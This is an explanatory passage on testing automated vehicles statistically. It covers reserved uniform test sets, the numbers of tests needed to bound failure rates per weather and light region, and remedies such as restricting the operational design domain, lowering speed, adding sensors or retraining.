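Errors in the exposure figures matter less in this example. If wet dusk were 2% of driving instead of 1%, the estimate would rise only from 10.3% to 10.6%. Such errors matter more when the failure rates differ greatly. Testers can't calculate the share of driving done at wet dusk by multiplying the share done in rain by the share done at dusk, because the two may not be independent. They need hourly or finer weather records matched with the operator's driving logs.

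### A uniform set kept apart

Testers should set aside a uniformly sampled set of test cases before they start looking for failures, and never use it for retraining or tuning. Neither the search nor the training then biases the failure rates measured on this set. To check a retrained system, testers run the old and new versions on the set and compare the cases where the results differ.

A set chosen from earlier failures is unsuitable for this purpose because some of those failures happened by chance, so even an unchanged system will seem to improve when it is retested. The reserved set also loses its value if developers use it to choose between many versions, because the winner may just happen to suit those cases. In simulation, developers can solve this by drawing a new set for the final comparison.

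### How many tests a failure rate needs

If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of test cases, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests,

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ tests with no failures, the limit is roughly $3/n$.

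Splitting each of the four variables into two classes, such as light and heavier rain, makes 16 regions. Testing each region 300 times takes 4,800 tests. At five minutes each, they take 400 hours, which is almost 17 days on one computer or about one day on 17. Running 300 tests on each of the 625 combinations would take one computer almost two years, so the regions for measuring failure rates have to be much broader than the spacing used to search for failures.

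The 95% confidence applies to each region separately. If every region had a true failure rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of the 16 would show no failures would be 55%. Having 95% confidence in all 16 limits at once takes 574 tests per region, or about 765 hours in total.

Good systems also often fail a test that allows no failures. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tests without one. Wiesbrock gives a formula for choosing a larger sample that allows some failures. If $p$ is the expected failure rate and $p_0$ is the limit, the number of tests must be at least

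$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\, s + z_\beta\, s_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2.$$

Here $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the standard deviation of a single test result at the expected rate, and $s_0$ is the same quantity at the limit. Each $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution, set by the accepted chance of an error.

The chance of rejecting a good system is $\alpha$, and the chance of accepting a bad one is $\beta$. With $p$ at 0.5%, $p_0$ at 1%, $\alpha$ at 20% and $\beta$ at 5%, the formula gives about 2,000 tests, and the tester can accept the system with up to 12 failures. This requires almost seven times as many tests as before, but a good system now passes about four times in five.

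The limit on the failure rate should apply to each region as well as to the average. Wiesbrock describes a system that may miss a person on the tracks at most once in 100 million cases. It misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed, but meets the requirement on average because it misses light-skinned people far less often. Similarly, a vehicle that performs well at noon in dry weather can have an acceptable average failure rate even if it fails too often at dusk in wet weather.

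Even a failure rate just below 1% is far too high for public roads. If each test case is a minute of driving at 15 m/s, a 1% rate means one failure every 90 kilometres. To show by the same method that failures happen less than once in a million miles, a tester would need about 5.4 million test cases without a failure, which would take 51 years on one computer. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) cites research by Amersbach and Winner that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed for statistical evidence and the number that computers can run. The 4,800 tests are therefore useful for comparing regions and software versions, but they can't establish that the vehicle is safe.

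### What to do about a bad region

When tests find a region with a high failure rate, the operator can restrict the operational design domain (ODD), make the vehicle slow down, add a sensor or retrain the software.

Restricting the ODD takes effect sooner than other remedies and doesn't require knowing why the vehicle fails, but it reduces operating hours by an amount that depends on how broadly the operator writes the restriction. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, dusk and dawn make up 4%, and the two are independent. Excluding only rain at dusk or dawn removes 0.4% of operating hours, while excluding all rain and all dusk and dawn removes 13.6%. The narrower rule is better if failures occur only when both conditions are present, which a designed experiment can show. Either rule works only if the vehicle or its operator recognises the condition in time, so tests past the boundary become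 more important after a restriction.

Stopping has risks of its own. Guo (2025), in *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis, points out that passengers may be unable to take over, and that parking at the roadside can disrupt traffic and lead to rear-end collisions. He prefers slowing down, and treats a vehicle as within its ODD while its braking distance is shorter than its detection distance. By this definition, the boundary depends on speed as well as weather. With detection distance $D$, a delay $t$ before braking and deceleration $a$, the highest safe speed is

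$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aD}.$$

If rain and low light reduce the detection distance to 25 metres, a car with a 1-second delay that brakes at 4 m/s² must drive no faster than 10.7 m/s, or about 39 km/h, to stop in time. Slowing down works well when the vehicle detects obstacles too late, but helps much less when a drop on the windscreen hides a pedestrian until the last moment or when the vehicle misjudges the depth of floodwater.

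A new sensor helps if the existing ones receive too little information, as a camera might on an unlit road. The software also has to act on the new data. The Toyota RAV4 that AAA tested hit the dummy car even though it had radar. A sensor takes longer to introduce than a speed limit because the company has to install it and retest the whole system.

Retraining is worth trying first if the training data lacked the region and the sensors still record enough information there. Chen and colleagues' camera controller, which never trained on wet sunsets, would be a good candidate. But retraining can make the system worse in other conditions, so the reserved uniform set should cover the whole test space.

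A sensible operator would immediately restrict the operational design domain (ODD) or lower the speed, then find the cause and decide whether to change the sensors or retrain the model. The restriction can end when the new version meets the limit in that region without performing worse elsewhere.

### Failures outside the known bad regions

Zhu recommends organising tests around difficult conditions. One objection is that a team that keeps testing at wet dusk will improve the vehicle's performance in those conditions but may never notice a failure at dry noon. Restricting the ODD or retraining would then shift the failures to conditions that nobody is testing.

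The reserved uniform set answers much of this objection. If a fault makes the vehicle fail throughout 1% of the test space, 300 uniform tests have a 95% chance of finding it. If a tester instead puts 270 of the 300 tests in wet dusk, the other 30 have only about a 26% chance of finding a fault that covers 1% of the remaining space. ISO 34502 notes that randomly selected scenarios can support the argument against unknown hazards, and it also allows testers to choose new scenarios based on earlier results. A team can do both if it fixes the number of uniform tests in advance and does not move them to wet dusk when failures appear there.

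Uniform sampling still can't find a failure that depends on a variable missing from the test space, such as deep standing water. Testers need other ways to find missing variables. Zhu held workshops in which experts worked through driving scenarios and looked for environmental conditions that could make a manoeuvre hazardous. She also built a program that reconstructs scenarios from real test drives in which the automated system disengaged. When a reconstructed scenario or a road incident involves a condition that the tests do not vary, testers should add it as a variable and draw a new uniform set that includes it.
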